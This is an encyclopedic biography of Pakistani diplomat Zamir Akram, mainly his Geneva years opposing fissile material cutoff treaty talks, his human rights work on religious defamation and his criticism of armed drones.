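# Zamir Akram: career of a Pakistani diplomat and ambassador to the UN in Geneva

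## From the foreign service to the Geneva post, 1978–2008

Zamir Akram (born 4 October 1953) is a Pakistani career diplomat who was his country's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva from 2008 to 2015. He defended Pakistan's refusal to let talks begin on a treaty to end production of nuclear weapons material. That refusal mattered well beyond Pakistan because a single government's objection can stop the body where the talks would take place. In 2014 he also called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

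Akram came to Geneva after thirty years spent largely on Afghanistan, India and the United States. UN Geneva's October 2008 notice, *New Permanent Representative of Pakistan Presents Credentials to Director-General of UNOG*, gives the fullest list of his postings, with titles and years but almost nothing about what he did. Accounts of his work come from a few press reports, a colleague's memories, and his own recollections in interviews and in his 2023 book, *The Security Imperative*.

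### Afghanistan and India, 1978–1994

Akram, who has a master's degree in international relations from the London School of Economics, joined the Foreign Service of Pakistan in 1978. UN Geneva lists him as "Selection Officer for the Soviet Union" from 1979 to 1982, presumably an error for section officer, a junior rank at the ministry in Islamabad. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, the year he took up the post. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Pakistan* shows that Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, was discussing outside help for the Afghan insurgents with American officials.

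Akram then served in Moscow (1982–1984) and Geneva (1984–1986) before returning to Islamabad as Director for Afghanistan from 1987 to 1989. During his time in that post, the Geneva Accords of April 1988 set the terms of the Soviet withdrawal, and the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. It is unclear from his job title how much of Pakistan's paperwork on the accords he drafted.

The Afghan war also shaped Pakistan's nuclear programme. Maleeha Lodhi, who was twice Akram's ambassador in Washington, reviewed his book in Dawn (*Deterrence and diplomacy*, 2023). She writes that Akram argues the war gave Pakistan "strategic space" because Washington needed Pakistan against the Soviets and held back its pressure as long as Pakistan tested no weapon, made no weapon core and shared no technology.

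Akram served in New Delhi from 1989 to 1994, a posting that began around the time of a war scare between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. A Stimson Center handbook (1998) described press reports from May 1990 in which CIA analysts rated a war as "probable" and Pakistan was "readying" its air force for a nuclear attack. The journalist Seymour Hersh later wrote that the two countries had come close to nuclear war, an account the Stimson Center called controversial. Diplomacy continued, and the two foreign secretaries, the top career diplomats on each side, met in New Delhi on 17–19 August 1992, according to a ministerial statement in the Parliament Digital Library's *Foreign Secretary level talks between India and Pakistan at New Delhi* (1992).

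In a 2011 interview, Arms Control Today's *The South Asian Nuclear Balance*, Akram recalled an initiative from this period. He said Pakistan had persuaded China to join a "5-plus-2" dialogue on nuclear build-up and security, which would have brought India and Pakistan together with the five permanent members of the Security Council, but India turned it down. He says "we" throughout, meaning Pakistan, and does not claim a personal role.

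### Washington and the nuclear tests, 1994–2002

When Akram reached Washington in 1994, relations between the US and Pakistan were bad because of the Pressler Amendment. Congress had adopted the amendment in 1985 to cut off all assistance to Pakistan if the US president could not certify that the country had no nuclear explosive device. In 1990, after the Soviets had left Afghanistan, the president could not certify this. In 1995, a speaker in Congress argued, in remarks published on GovInfo, that the law had failed because it penalised only one party to a regional arms race.

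Pakistan had also paid for F-16 fighters that the United States would not deliver. Lodhi recounts how Senator Hank Brown offered to amend the law to restore economic aid and release the embargoed equipment. In return for its support and the aircraft, the Clinton administration wanted a "cap" on Pakistan's nuclear programme. Pakistan refused, and its army chief, General Waheed Kakar, told the Americans they could keep the planes. The Brown Amendment eventually lifted the economic sanctions and released $368 million of military equipment, but not the F-16s.

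Akram claims a role more clearly in this episode than in any other from his early career. In SouthAsia's *Pakistan needs not to be apologetic about its nuclear program* (2023), he said of the sanctions talks, "I was part of the dialogue, too." He added that the amendment met opposition "even from the Clinton administration" and that he drew on his own notes for the book. Lodhi's account agrees with his on the substance and credits the whole embassy with lobbying hard. Neither account makes clear which meetings Akram attended or what he said there. Lodhi is also a friendly witness, writing about a former deputy's book and her own time as ambassador.

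India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and Pakistan followed within the month. UN Geneva has Akram leaving Washington in 1998 and becoming Director General for South Asia at the ministry the same year, without giving months, so he could have been in either capital when the tests took place. His new desk covered India during two turbulent years:

- In February 1999 the prime ministers of the two countries met in Lahore and agreed to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, as set out in NTI's *Lahore Declaration*.
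- By summer they were fighting in the Kargil region of Kashmir. On 4 July President Clinton and Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed on "concrete steps" to restore the Line of Control that divides the territory, according to The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan* (1999).
- In October the army ousted Sharif.

Talks with Washington after the tests covered a test ban, fissile material, export controls and possible limits on Pakistan's programme. The Arms Control Association judged at the time that the talks had produced little concrete progress.

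Lodhi reports that Akram's book covers these talks in detail. Akram also described to Arms Control Today Pakistan's main offer to India from the same period, the "strategic restraint regime" of 1998–1999. Both countries would promise not to test nuclear weapons or deploy destabilising systems such as missile defences or submarine-launched missiles. They would also discuss balanced cuts in conventional forces and open a political dialogue on disputes including Kashmir. He said the offer led to advance warning of missile tests and military exercises, "these kinds of small things". Associated Press of Pakistan's *Former diplomat Zamir Akram's book about Pak nuclear deterrence, diplomacy launched* reports that he called Pakistan's nuclear tests the country's finest hour.

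Akram returned to Washington in February 2000 as deputy chief of mission, the embassy's second-in-command. On the morning of 11 September 2001 he was on Capitol Hill with Lodhi and the head of Pakistan's military intelligence service, Lieutenant General Mahmood Ahmed, who was visiting at the CIA's invitation. They were discussing al-Qaeda, among other subjects, with the chairs of the two congressional intelligence committees. Pakistan's defence attaché at the time told Abbas (2015), in *Throwback to 9/11*, that Akram stepped out, came back with a note and put it in front of Mahmood just as an aide handed a similar one to Representative Porter Goss, and that Goss then told the room a plane had hit the World Trade Center.

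Two days later the United States gave Mahmood seven demands, including landing rights, intelligence and a break with the Taliban. President Pervez Musharraf accepted "without conditions" the next day, according to documents at the National Security Archive. The attaché recalled fourteen years later that Akram was at the meeting on the 11th, but his account does not establish what Akram did in the negotiations that followed.

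### Nepal and the Prime Minister's Office, 2002–2008

Akram's first ambassadorship was to Nepal. In June 2002, when he was still in Washington, Dawn's *Zameer named envoy to Nepal*, which spells his name differently, reported that he would leave by the end of July. This contradicts the Nepali Times' *The real issue is about security vs terrorism*, which says he arrived in Nepal in early 2002.

Nepal's government was fighting a Maoist insurgency that had killed more than 11,000 people since 1996. On 1 February 2005 King Gyanendra dismissed the cabinet and took power himself, and India and Britain suspended military aid. In March Akram told a state-run Nepali newspaper that Pakistan had offered training. Dawn quoted him as saying, "We are also ready to provide arms if that is required by Nepal." The remark angered India, because it was Nepal's main arms supplier and was using the embargo to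 press for a return to democracy. According to The Irish Times' *Pakistan's offer to Nepal angers India*, the Indian cabinet's security committee planned to discuss the remark that week.

Akram was probably speaking for his government. Pakistan's prime minister, Shaukat Aziz, had already offered the king military training and help with defence on a visit four months earlier (Dawn, *King lauds Pakistan's support*, 2004). Akram went further by explicitly mentioning arms, and he did so after the coup had changed what such an offer meant. In his farewell interview with the Nepali Times, he said that Pakistan considered the takeover Nepal's internal affair, and that the real issue was "security versus terrorism" more than democracy.

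His next post was Additional Secretary for Foreign Affairs in the Prime Minister's Office. Sources disagree on whether he started in 2004 or 2005, but 2005 is much more likely. UN Geneva gives 2005. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former officials and scholars who work on nuclear disarmament, gives 2004 to 2008 in its member profile, APLN's *Zamir Akram*, as does a book review, Defence Journal's *The Security Imperative*. But Akram was still in Kathmandu in March 2005, when Dawn called him the "outgoing" ambassador, and the Nepali Times interview refers to the new job as still to come.

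The end date is less clear. Arms Control Today lists him as the foreign ministry's additional secretary for disarmament and arms control from 2007 to 2008. UN Geneva also mentions this post but doesn't date it separately. A US embassy cable from July 2007, republished by Scoop, lists him as a foreign ministry additional secretary at a meeting between Aziz and the American ambassador. This is consistent with a move to the ministry by mid-2007, although attending the prime minister's meetings fits the older job equally well. APLN may have combined the two jobs into one.

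APLN also describes Akram as "responsible for Pakistan's Foreign and Security policies" in the Prime Minister's Office, a generous description of an official who served under a prime minister and a foreign minister. The 2007 cable gives a better idea of his daily work, which included militancy in the tribal areas on the Afghan border and a planned gas pipeline from Iran. Over the same years, the United States negotiated a civil nuclear agreement with India. This led in 2008 to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) waiver, which exempted India from the nuclear exporting countries' rule requiring inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities. Akram later spent much of his time in Geneva arguing about the waiver's consequences.

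### Zamir and Munir Akram

Akram's elder brother Munir, also a diplomat, was Pakistan's ambassador to the UN in Geneva from 1995 to 2002, then in New York from 2002 to 2008 and again from November 2019, according to Pakistan Mission to the UN's *Munir Akram*. Both brothers had earlier held junior posts in Geneva, Munir from 1979 to 1982, according to the *Munir Akram CV*, and Zamir from 1984 to 1986. They are easiest to tell apart by year, so an "Ambassador Akram" speaking for Pakistan in Geneva in 1998 is Munir, while one speaking there in 2010 is Zamir.

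The News' profile of Munir, *Master diplomat Akram back to UN*, also wrongly says that Zamir had been Pakistan's "HC" in New Delhi, meaning high commissioner, the title Commonwealth countries use for ambassadors to one another. UN Geneva lists New Delhi only as a posting from 1989 to 1994, and Dawn described Nepal in 2002 as his first ambassadorial appointment, which rules out an earlier one in India.

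Akram did come close to becoming envoy to India in 2006. In July, Rediff's *Zamir Akram may be next Pak envoy to India* (2006) cited a report in The News itself that he was the likely choice. By mid-August the president and prime minister had approved Shahid Malik instead, according to Dawn's *New envoy to India named* (2006). Dawn's *New HC to India named* (2006) reported the official announcement in September. The later profile may well reflect the 2006 story.

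### What the Geneva ambassador does

In October 2008 Akram became Pakistan's Permanent Representative in Geneva, the title for a country's ambassador to the UN or one of its offices. He spoke for Pakistan on disarmament, human rights and humanitarian affairs. The forums for these subjects have rules that differ widely in how much power they give a single country. Countries also discuss disarmament in New York, in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly.

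| Forum | Who decides | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on Disarmament (CD), Geneva | 65 member states | Consensus | Treaty texts, which each state may join or not |
| Human Rights Council, Geneva | 47 states that the General Assembly elects | Majority vote | Non-binding resolutions |
| First Committee, New York | All UN member states | Majority vote | Recommendations to the full General Assembly |
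| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | States that have joined this 1980 treaty | Consensus | Protocols on particular weapons, binding on the states that accept them |

In the Conference on Disarmament (CD), even the programme of work requires consensus, so one government can prevent a negotiation from starting. Akram acknowledged to Arms Control Today that Pakistan was doing this: "okay, we're blocking in the CD, but they can take it out". He meant that other countries were free to negotiate elsewhere. He conceded that Pakistan could not stop the UN from setting up a group of experts on the subject, but pointed out that nobody had to attend.

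Consensus in the CCW gives each party similar power to block a new protocol, such as the one that bans blinding lasers. In the Human Rights Council, a lone objector is outvoted, so a state needs others to vote with it. Pakistan belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a bloc of Muslim-majority and other states called the Organisation of the Islamic Conference until June 2011. OIC members agree on positions, which their coordinator presents, a role Akram held for Pakistan. The OIC has no vote in the Council, and each member with a seat votes for itself.

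As an ambassador, Akram spoke in Geneva on instructions. His statements for the OIC were even less directly his own, because he was speaking for dozens of governments. He may have agreed with every line, or helped to write the instructions, but the speeches alone cannot show this. Even in the 2011 interview, outside a formal meeting, he ended an answer with "That's our position."

His later work is somewhat more personal. According to SouthAsia's review, *The Security Imperative* (2025), Akram presents the book as a personal reflection rather than an academic treatise. In the 2023 interview about it, he says "in my view" when he accuses the West of bias against any Muslim country with nuclear weapons. But by then he was an adviser to the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, so he still worked for the government whose policy he was defending.

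## Opposing talks on a nuclear material treaty, 2009–2015

For most of his time in Geneva, Akram had to explain why Pakistan would not let the Conference on Disarmament (CD) negotiate a fissile material cutoff treaty (FMCT). The treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly called for one by consensus in December 1993, with Pakistan's support, but governments disagreed about whether it should cover existing stocks. A ban on future production alone would let countries with large stocks keep building warheads, while those with small stocks would soon run out of material.

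In March 1995 Gerald Shannon, Canada's ambassador, found a formula that allowed everyone to agree to talk. *Playing the Nuclear Game*, a 2010 article by Mian and Nayyar, two researchers at Princeton University, explains that the Shannon mandate provided for a ban on production but let any state raise the issue of existing stocks once negotiations began. Fourteen years later India and Pakistan still read the mandate in opposite ways. At a CD meeting in May 2009, India's ambassador said the treaty would focus on future production, while Akram said that covering stocks was a "sine qua non" for ending the arms race.

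Pakistan's objection predated Akram's posting. His brother Munir, who held the same job in 1998, told the CD that year that Pakistan could not agree to "freeze inequality", and he objected even to the word "cut-off". But Pakistan's policy was more flexible than his words suggest. Under American pressure after its nuclear tests, it agreed that year to talks on Shannon's terms. Mian and Nayyar also cite a newspaper report from October 1998 in which the foreign minister said scientists saw no harm in signing, because Pakistan had enough material. The CD set up a committee in late 1998 but made almost no progress, and it could not agree to revive the committee in 1999.

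### From consent to refusal, 2009–2010

On 29 May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament (CD) adopted its first programme of work in ten years. One working group would negotiate an FMCT on the basis of the Shannon mandate. Three others would discuss nuclear disarmament, an arms race in outer space, and "negative security assurances", which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none. The CD's *Final record of the one thousand one hundred and thirty-ninth plenary meeting* (2009) shows that Akram called the plan "not a perfect document" but joined the consensus. He asked for a balanced division of time among the groups and a fair regional spread of chairs.

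Those requests became the obstacle over the summer. By late August, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Continues Efforts to Reach Consensus* (2009), Akram had accepted most of the proposed amendments but wanted the CD to ensure "balanced outcomes" on all four subjects. This wording would have tied progress on the FMCT to three subjects on which the plan provided only for discussion, though Iran thought it harmless. The meeting then stalled over whether members had seen Pakistan's text (China and Brazil had not), and the 2009 session ended without negotiations.

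On 13 January 2010 Pakistan's National Command Authority, the body under the prime minister that decides nuclear policy, announced that it would not support any measure "prejudicial to its legitimate national security interests". Akram (2010) sent the statement to the CD in *Letter dated 19 January 2010 from the Permanent Representative of Pakistan* as the clear expression of his country's position.

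On the same day, Akram delayed adoption of the CD's agenda for the year. Auner's *Pakistan Raises New Issues at Stalled CD* reports that Akram wanted to add missiles and regional control of conventional arms. India opposed the regional item but was open to discussing some aspects of missile control. *Pakistan Will Oppose the Fissile Materials Cut-Off Treaty*, a commentary from the Indian think tank IDSA, described both proposed additions as aimed directly at India. That seems right, at least for conventional arms, since India's military budget that year was more than $35 billion and Pakistan's was just over $4 billion. The CD then adopted the agenda without amendments, as Reaching Critical Will's *CD adopts its agenda, discusses importance of a programme of work* records.

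Blocking the programme of work mattered much more, because it prevented any negotiation. US diplomats noted in a leaked cable, published by Scoop as *2010 Conference On Disarmament*, that Akram avoided mentioning fissile material on 4 February and talked about the other subjects instead. A week later the CD's secretary-general, Sergei Ordzhonikidze, described its progress as "not even zero, it was minus". According to another cable that Scoop published, Pakistan then openly rejected the 2009 plan, using its document number to announce that "1864 is dead".

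### The case against a production-only ban

Akram gave the full argument on 18 February 2010. He said Pakistan had let the 2009 plan pass because it hoped that new leaders in "one of the major powers", plainly the United States, would restrain nuclear trade with India. By June 2009 it had given up that hope. The summary by UN Geneva (2010) and his later remarks give the following chain of reasoning:

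1. A ban on future production would make any existing gap between the Indian and Pakistani stocks permanent.
2. The NSG waiver would widen the gap. India had been dividing limited domestic uranium between power stations and weapons. With imported fuel for the power stations, it could use more of its own uranium for weapons.
3. Inspections were not foolproof, so India might also secretly divert imported material.
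4. Pakistan therefore had to produce more before it could accept a halt. Akram put this most openly in 2011.

He also thought the treaty's supporters were hypocrites. Members of the NSG had approved the waiver, he said, "because their greed got the better of their principles". In *Enhancing collective security through action*, Fihn and Acheson, two observers from a disarmament group, report that Akram also thought the treaty would burden only Pakistan. He reasoned that the established nuclear powers had already stopped production, Israel had a special status and India had its waiver.

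An example with invented figures helps test the argument. Country A has 100 kg of weapons material and Country B has 80 kg. A makes 4 kg a year, or 10 kg if it imports fuel for its power stations. B makes 6 kg a year. A also has 50 kg of civilian plutonium that it could put into weapons.

| Invented case | Country A (kg) | Country B (kg) | Gap (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production ban today | 100 | 80 | 20 |
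| Production ban today, but A puts its civilian plutonium into weapons | 150 | 80 | 70 |
| Ban in five years, no fuel imports | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| Ban in five years, A imports fuel | 150 | 110 | 40 |
| Ban in five years, A imports fuel and B doubles its output | 150 | 140 | 10 |

The waiver is an odd reason to oppose a ban, given these numbers. Imported fuel helps A make more weapons material only while such production is legal, so an early, effective ban would prevent this. Waiting is better for B only if it can expand fast enough. The civilian plutonium is a much stronger objection, because a ban on production would not affect it.

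Mian and Nayyar estimated that in 2009 Pakistan had about two tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 100 kg of weapons plutonium, enough for perhaps 100 simple weapons, while India had about 700 kg of weapons plutonium, enough for about 140. They called these holdings roughly similar, partly because better designs would let Pakistan make more weapons from its uranium. But India may also have separated almost seven tonnes of plutonium from power-reactor fuel, enough for perhaps 700 weapons. India says this plutonium is fuel for breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium as they run.

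International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan has blocked the start of talks* identifies this plutonium as the likely source of the perceived gap. The panel suggested that India could ease the arms race by declaring the plutonium and the breeder programme civilian and opening them to international inspection. (Mian and Nayyar both belong to the panel, so its estimates are not an independent check on theirs.)

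Akram's fear of diversion is reasonable, but it is a better argument for strong inspections than for refusing to negotiate them. He made nearly that point in May 2009, when he noted that negotiators had worked out the inspection rules for the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties during the talks on those treaties.

The replies on 18 February mostly concerned this question of timing. India's ambassador called Akram's remarks "baseless" and said the CD was no place for regional disputes. Germany's ambassador said Pakistan could raise all its points in the negotiations, as the four powers had done over Berlin. Ordzhonikidze said he could not see how a mere programme of work would hamper anyone's security. Japan's ambassador objected to Akram's claim that an FMCT would only prevent proliferation, and called it an indispensable step towards disarmament. Akram answered that, if so, the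 treaty's supporters should also agree to reduce existing stocks.

Akram called the invitation to settle things later a blind alley "in total darkness". His concern had some basis. Pakistan could in principle veto the final text, but when India objected to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, other states took it to the General Assembly, which opened it for signature. Mian and Nayyar point to another risk. If negotiations went well, governments might press Pakistan to suspend production while the talks continued, which would make its investment in the two additional plutonium reactors it was building at Khushab look wasted.

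Mian and Nayyar also doubted that the gap with India fully explained Pakistan's opposition. They argued that Pakistan's army wanted lighter plutonium warheads and that its nuclear establishment wanted to grow. The United States needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban and did not press it hard. Akram had said Pakistan was ready to stand in "splendid isolation", and Mian and Nayyar observed that isolation had so far done it little harm.

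On 25 January 2011 Akram told the Conference on Disarmament that Pakistan's opposition had hardened. He now also objected to American support for India's eventual membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which he called an "irresponsible undertaking", according to Crail's *Pakistan's Nuclear Buildup Vexes FMCT Talks*. Rediff's *Pakistan blocks nuke talks over support for India* (2011) reported that he had told reporters the week before that the waiver would enable India to add 40 warheads a year. Mian and Nayyar give the same number as an upper limit, which India could reach only if it overcame problems with refuelling its reactors and reprocessing the fuel. The United States replied that waiting "ad infinitum" was not viable, according to the conference's record.

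### The 2011 interview

Akram was more candid with Arms Control Today, which interviewed him in Washington on 18 October 2011. When the magazine pointed out that independent estimates put the two countries' stocks at roughly the same level, he did not dispute it. "Whatever the count may be," he said, the waiver was the "game changer" because of what India could do with it later.

The interviewer then asked why Pakistan would not freeze the gap while it was small, if India's larger programme was going to widen it. Akram answered that Pakistan needed time to produce enough for a credible deterrent, one that could survive an attack and still strike back. He could not say how much was enough, because that depended on India. The aim was that "even if there is a gap, it's not a huge, big gap". This is coherent if Pakistan can build quickly, as in the last row of the invented example, but it sets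 no stopping point. When the interviewer suggested as much, Akram said only that Pakistan would build until it felt "comfortable".

He dismissed the Shannon mandate as "an eyewash", a way of fudging a difficult issue. He said the major powers had stated in informal meetings that they would not include stocks, and he expected them to finish the treaty quickly on their own terms. He argued that ambiguity had been acceptable in the late 1990s but not after the NSG waiver. However, the NSG granted the waiver in 2008 and Akram accepted talks on Shannon's basis in May 2009, so the dates don't quite fit. His earlier explanation, that Pakistan had hoped for a change of policy in Washington, accounts for the reversal better.

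Akram's suggestion that others negotiate elsewhere also conceded little. He proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers turn their production moratoriums into a treaty among themselves, with India if it wished to join. Such a treaty would not have bound Pakistan, and in February 2010 he had called taking the FMCT out of the CD "an empty initiative". He said he was happy for the CD to discuss technical questions without negotiating, as it had done for years with chemical weapons. But when Australia and Japan hosted expert talks on definitions in February 2011, Pakistan and China stayed away, on the grounds that outside talks did not bind the CD.

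Near the end of the interview, Akram said Pakistan would enter negotiations if it had a waiver like India's, even with an ambiguous mandate, though he would have liked a clearer one. The interviewer objected that a waiver would do little for Pakistan's supply of weapons material, since Pakistan had a smaller civilian programme than India and no comparable shortage of uranium. Akram replied that the principle of equal treatment mattered more. He also acknowledged that a single member could block a waiver because the NSG works by consensus, the same rule Pakistan was using to block talks in Geneva.

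Nayyar's letter in reply, *Pakistan's Conditions for an FMCT* in Arms Control Today, called this a potentially important shift but said Pakistan was asking a great deal in return. He noted that Akram had not promised that Pakistan would stop producing material during the talks or sign the resulting treaty, so it might drag out negotiations while it built up its stock. Nayyar also warned that Pakistan could lose the quiet support of countries that really did want a treaty to cover stocks, since its own objection would "melt away" in exchange for a waiver. This is the most damaging criticism of Akram's position, and it rests on Akram's own words. If unequal stocks threatened Pakistan's survival, permission to buy reactors would not remove the threat.

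The interviewer also asked whether having smaller nuclear weapons for battlefield use made nuclear war more likely by lowering the threshold for use. "It does," Akram said, but he defended them as the most cost-effective response to India's conventional build-up and to Cold Start, an Indian doctrine of quick, limited strikes into Pakistan. He said Pakistan could not afford to match India "tank for tank, aircraft for aircraft, submarine for submarine". He wanted better hotlines and advance notifications to reduce the danger, and admitted that nobody had used the existing hotline in some crises.

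### Who else was blocking, and the 2014 proposal

Akram often complained that critics singled Pakistan out. In February 2010 he told Ordzhonikidze that Pakistan had been inflexible for only "some months", while others had blocked the CD for twelve years. He repeated the point in the First Committee in October 2012. Dawn quoted him as saying there was "also no consensus" on negotiating nuclear disarmament, security assurances or the prevention of an arms race in space, although Pakistan was ready to negotiate on all three.

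He was right about the history. The CD had produced nothing since the test ban talks ended in 1996. During the Bush administration, the United States insisted on an FMCT without verification and rejected talks on the other subjects, while other states refused to take up the FMCT alone. Mian and Nayyar suspect that some governments were also using Pakistan's opposition to conceal their own. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had told President Clinton in 1999 that Israel would never sign. But this history explains the CD's earlier failures better than the one after May 2009, when every member had accepted a plan and Pakistan withdrew its consent. In 2011, Crail described Pakistan as the only country that had blocked the start of FMCT talks for more than two years. Pakistan also risked little by offering to negotiate on disarmament instead, as long as the larger nuclear powers refused.

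On 4 and 5 June 2014 Akram finally said in detail what kind of treaty Pakistan wanted, according to International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014). Only material in deployed warheads, or in warhead components in storage, would stay free of inspection. Inspectors would watch over everything else:

- material set aside for new or refurbished warheads
- spent fuel and separated plutonium from uninspected reactors
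- material from retired warheads, and any surplus to military needs
- fuel for naval reactors
- civilian material

The second item would cover India's power-reactor plutonium. The first would leave nuclear powers without a working reserve and so freeze their arsenals. The panel noted that this would suit Pakistan, which had an estimated 100–120 warheads in 2014 compared with India's 90–110, and suspected that Pakistan meant to keep all its own material as warhead components. Inspectors would also need access to naval bases and warhead dismantling plants. As a fallback, Akram proposed that states unwilling to give up their reserves could cut them, through "mutual and balanced reductions", to the minimum needed to maintain their arsenals safely.

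Other governments could at least bargain over the proposal. But Akram also said Pakistan would not join a consensus unless the mandate included stocks "upfront without any ambiguity". That was a harder line than his "yes" in 2011, so either the offer had lapsed or he had gone further in the interview than his government would.

### The treaty in 2025 and 2026

Pakistan has kept its position since Akram's posting ended. *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*, from the country's UN mission in Geneva, says Pakistan stayed out of both the UN expert group on the treaty set up in 2014 and that group's successor. In the First Committee in 2025, Pakistan called a production-only ban a "non-starter". That year it also voted against a paragraph asking the CD to bear in mind the 2009 programme of work, which Akram had accepted.

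Negotiations still have not begun. The CD has tried to work around the problem with subsidiary bodies, but the 2022 decision required consensus on their reports, first in each body and then in the full CD (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Twelve countries, including Japan, Germany and Nigeria, still list the FMCT among their priorities in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference*.

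Akram's alternative, a treaty among the five nuclear powers, would face its own problem. CISS's *Strat View 2026* (2026) reports that the United States told the CD in 2026 that China was the only one of the five without a moratorium on production.

Pakistan took over the CD's rotating presidency on 17 August 2026, for the last part of that year's session. Its representative, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, defended the institution much as Akram had in 2012. He said a bus is not at fault if its passengers cannot agree on a destination (Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026)).

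The size of the gap is still uncertain. In 2014 the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that India had about 0.57 tonnes of weapons plutonium and Pakistan 0.17 tonnes. Pakistan also had 3.1 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, and India had another 5 tonnes of uninspected power-reactor plutonium. Both Indian figures are lower than the 2009 estimates, presumably because analysts revised their assumptions, so the trend is also unclear. Pakistan had started its third plutonium reactor in 2013 and was building a fourth, and its stock in 2026 is almost certainly larger. In a 2010 article, Mian and Nayyar projected that by 2020 Pakistan could have about 450 kg of weapons plutonium and India 1,000–1,500 kg, but these forecasts depended partly on how well India's breeder reactor worked.

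## Human rights, armed drones and the call to ban autonomous weapons, 2008–2015

Akram could block talks in the Conference on Disarmament on his own, but he needed votes in the Human Rights Council. As coordinator for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), he could usually count on the votes of a large bloc. He worked mainly on two causes: protecting religion from insult and restraining American drone strikes in Pakistan. The campaign against drones then led Pakistan to call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

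### Defamation of religions and resolution 16/18

Pakistan first raised religious insult at the UN in 1999, when Akram's brother Munir was ambassador in Geneva. Its draft, on behalf of the OIC, condemned the "defamation of Islam". Western governments objected to singling out one faith, and the Commission on Human Rights, the Council's predecessor, adopted a text on "defamation of religions" instead. The OIC brought back a version almost every year. Critics feared that governments would cite these texts to defend blasphemy laws.

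In March 2009 Akram told the Council that defamation of religions caused hatred and violence against believers, and that states should deal with the cause as well as the effects. Opponents replied that human rights belong to people, not religions. A court can decide whether a newspaper has lied about someone, but it has no neutral way to decide whether someone has defamed a religion, since one faith's central teaching may be another's blasphemy. Pakistan was also an awkward sponsor, because its own law allowed the death penalty for insulting the Prophet Muhammad. Even if insults lead to violence, as Akram argued, a state can punish the violence and anyone who incites it without outlawing defamation of religion.

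Support for the resolution was slipping. It passed by 23 votes to 11 in 2009, with 13 abstentions, and by 20 to 17 in 2010, with 8 abstentions. The 2010 resolution would have failed if two supporters had changed sides. Early in 2011, gunmen in Pakistan murdered Salman Taseer, the governor of Punjab, and Shahbaz Bhatti, the federal minister for minorities, who had both criticised the blasphemy law.

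On 24 March 2011, three weeks after Bhatti's death, Akram introduced a different text for the OIC, negotiated with the United States and other Western governments. The Council adopted it without a vote as resolution 16/18. The resolution drops the phrase "defamation of religions", and its title refers instead to intolerance and violence against "persons based on religion or belief". It calls on states to train officials, watch for tension between communities and speak out against intolerance, and it recommends open debate as a protection against religious hatred. The only speech it calls on states to criminalize is incitement to imminent violence.

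The United States treated this as a real compromise, and there is a good case for that. The OIC gave up its central phrase while it still had a thin majority, and the new text protects people, including atheists, rather than beliefs.

Sceptics thought the OIC had put its old aim in new words. The resolution also condemns advocacy of religious hatred that amounts to incitement to "discrimination, hostility or violence", a phrase from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. "Hostility" is vague enough that a government could apply it to mockery. The sceptics' best evidence came from Akram himself, who said when he introduced the text that it did not replace the earlier defamation resolutions, which remained valid. In September 2012, during protests in many Muslim countries over an American-made film mocking Muhammad, he again asked for legal protection against religious hatred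 and defamation.

The OIC seems to have changed its method more than its aim. But the change mattered, because the Council kept to the 2011 approach for the rest of Akram's posting and did not go back to "defamation of religions". The old division was still there in July 2023, when Pakistan led the OIC in asking states to prosecute acts of religious hatred after Koran burnings in Sweden. The Council agreed by 28 votes to 12, with the United States, Britain, France and Germany against.

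### Armed drones

The United States had been attacking militants in Pakistan's tribal areas with armed drones since 2004. According to the transcript in Wareham (2013), *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’*, a lawyers' association told the Council in May 2013 that the strikes had killed about 3,000 people in Pakistan, many of them civilians. Mary Wareham, of Human Rights Watch, coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on autonomous weapons.

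Akram objected to armed drones partly on grounds of sovereignty. On 16 October 2013 he told the First Committee that using them on another state's territory, outside a conflict zone, violated international law (summarised in the United Nations' *Removing Roadblocks to Progress with ‘Virtually Moribund’ Disarmament Machinery Informs Debate* (2013)). A year later he said that a state could not claim self-defence without an imminent danger. He also criticised "signature strikes", in which the attacker picks targets by their pattern of behaviour, often without knowing who they are. He said that such strikes, without credible information against the target or any due process, amounted to extrajudicial killings (Aaj News' *Pakistan calls for ban on autonomous weapons* (2014)).

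Later in October 2013, The Washington Post reported on secret documents showing that Pakistani officials had for years endorsed the American drone programme and received briefings on strikes. Private consent would weaken Pakistan's complaint about sovereignty, but not its complaint about the killing of civilians.

Akram wanted rules for drones rather than a ban. He asked for international norms to keep their use strictly within the UN Charter, human rights law and humanitarian law, according to The Express Tribune's *General Assembly panel* (2013). A ban would have been inconvenient for Pakistan, which tested its own armed drone in March 2015 and used it against militants that September.

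On 28 March 2014 the Human Rights Council adopted Pakistan's resolution 25/22 on drones by 27 votes to 6, with 14 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Macedonia voted against. The Council urged states to ensure that their drone strikes comply with international law, including the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm. The resolution names no country, and Akram said it was meant to support a principle rather than to shame anyone. The United States had stayed away from the negotiations and argued that the Council was the wrong place to discuss particular weapons.

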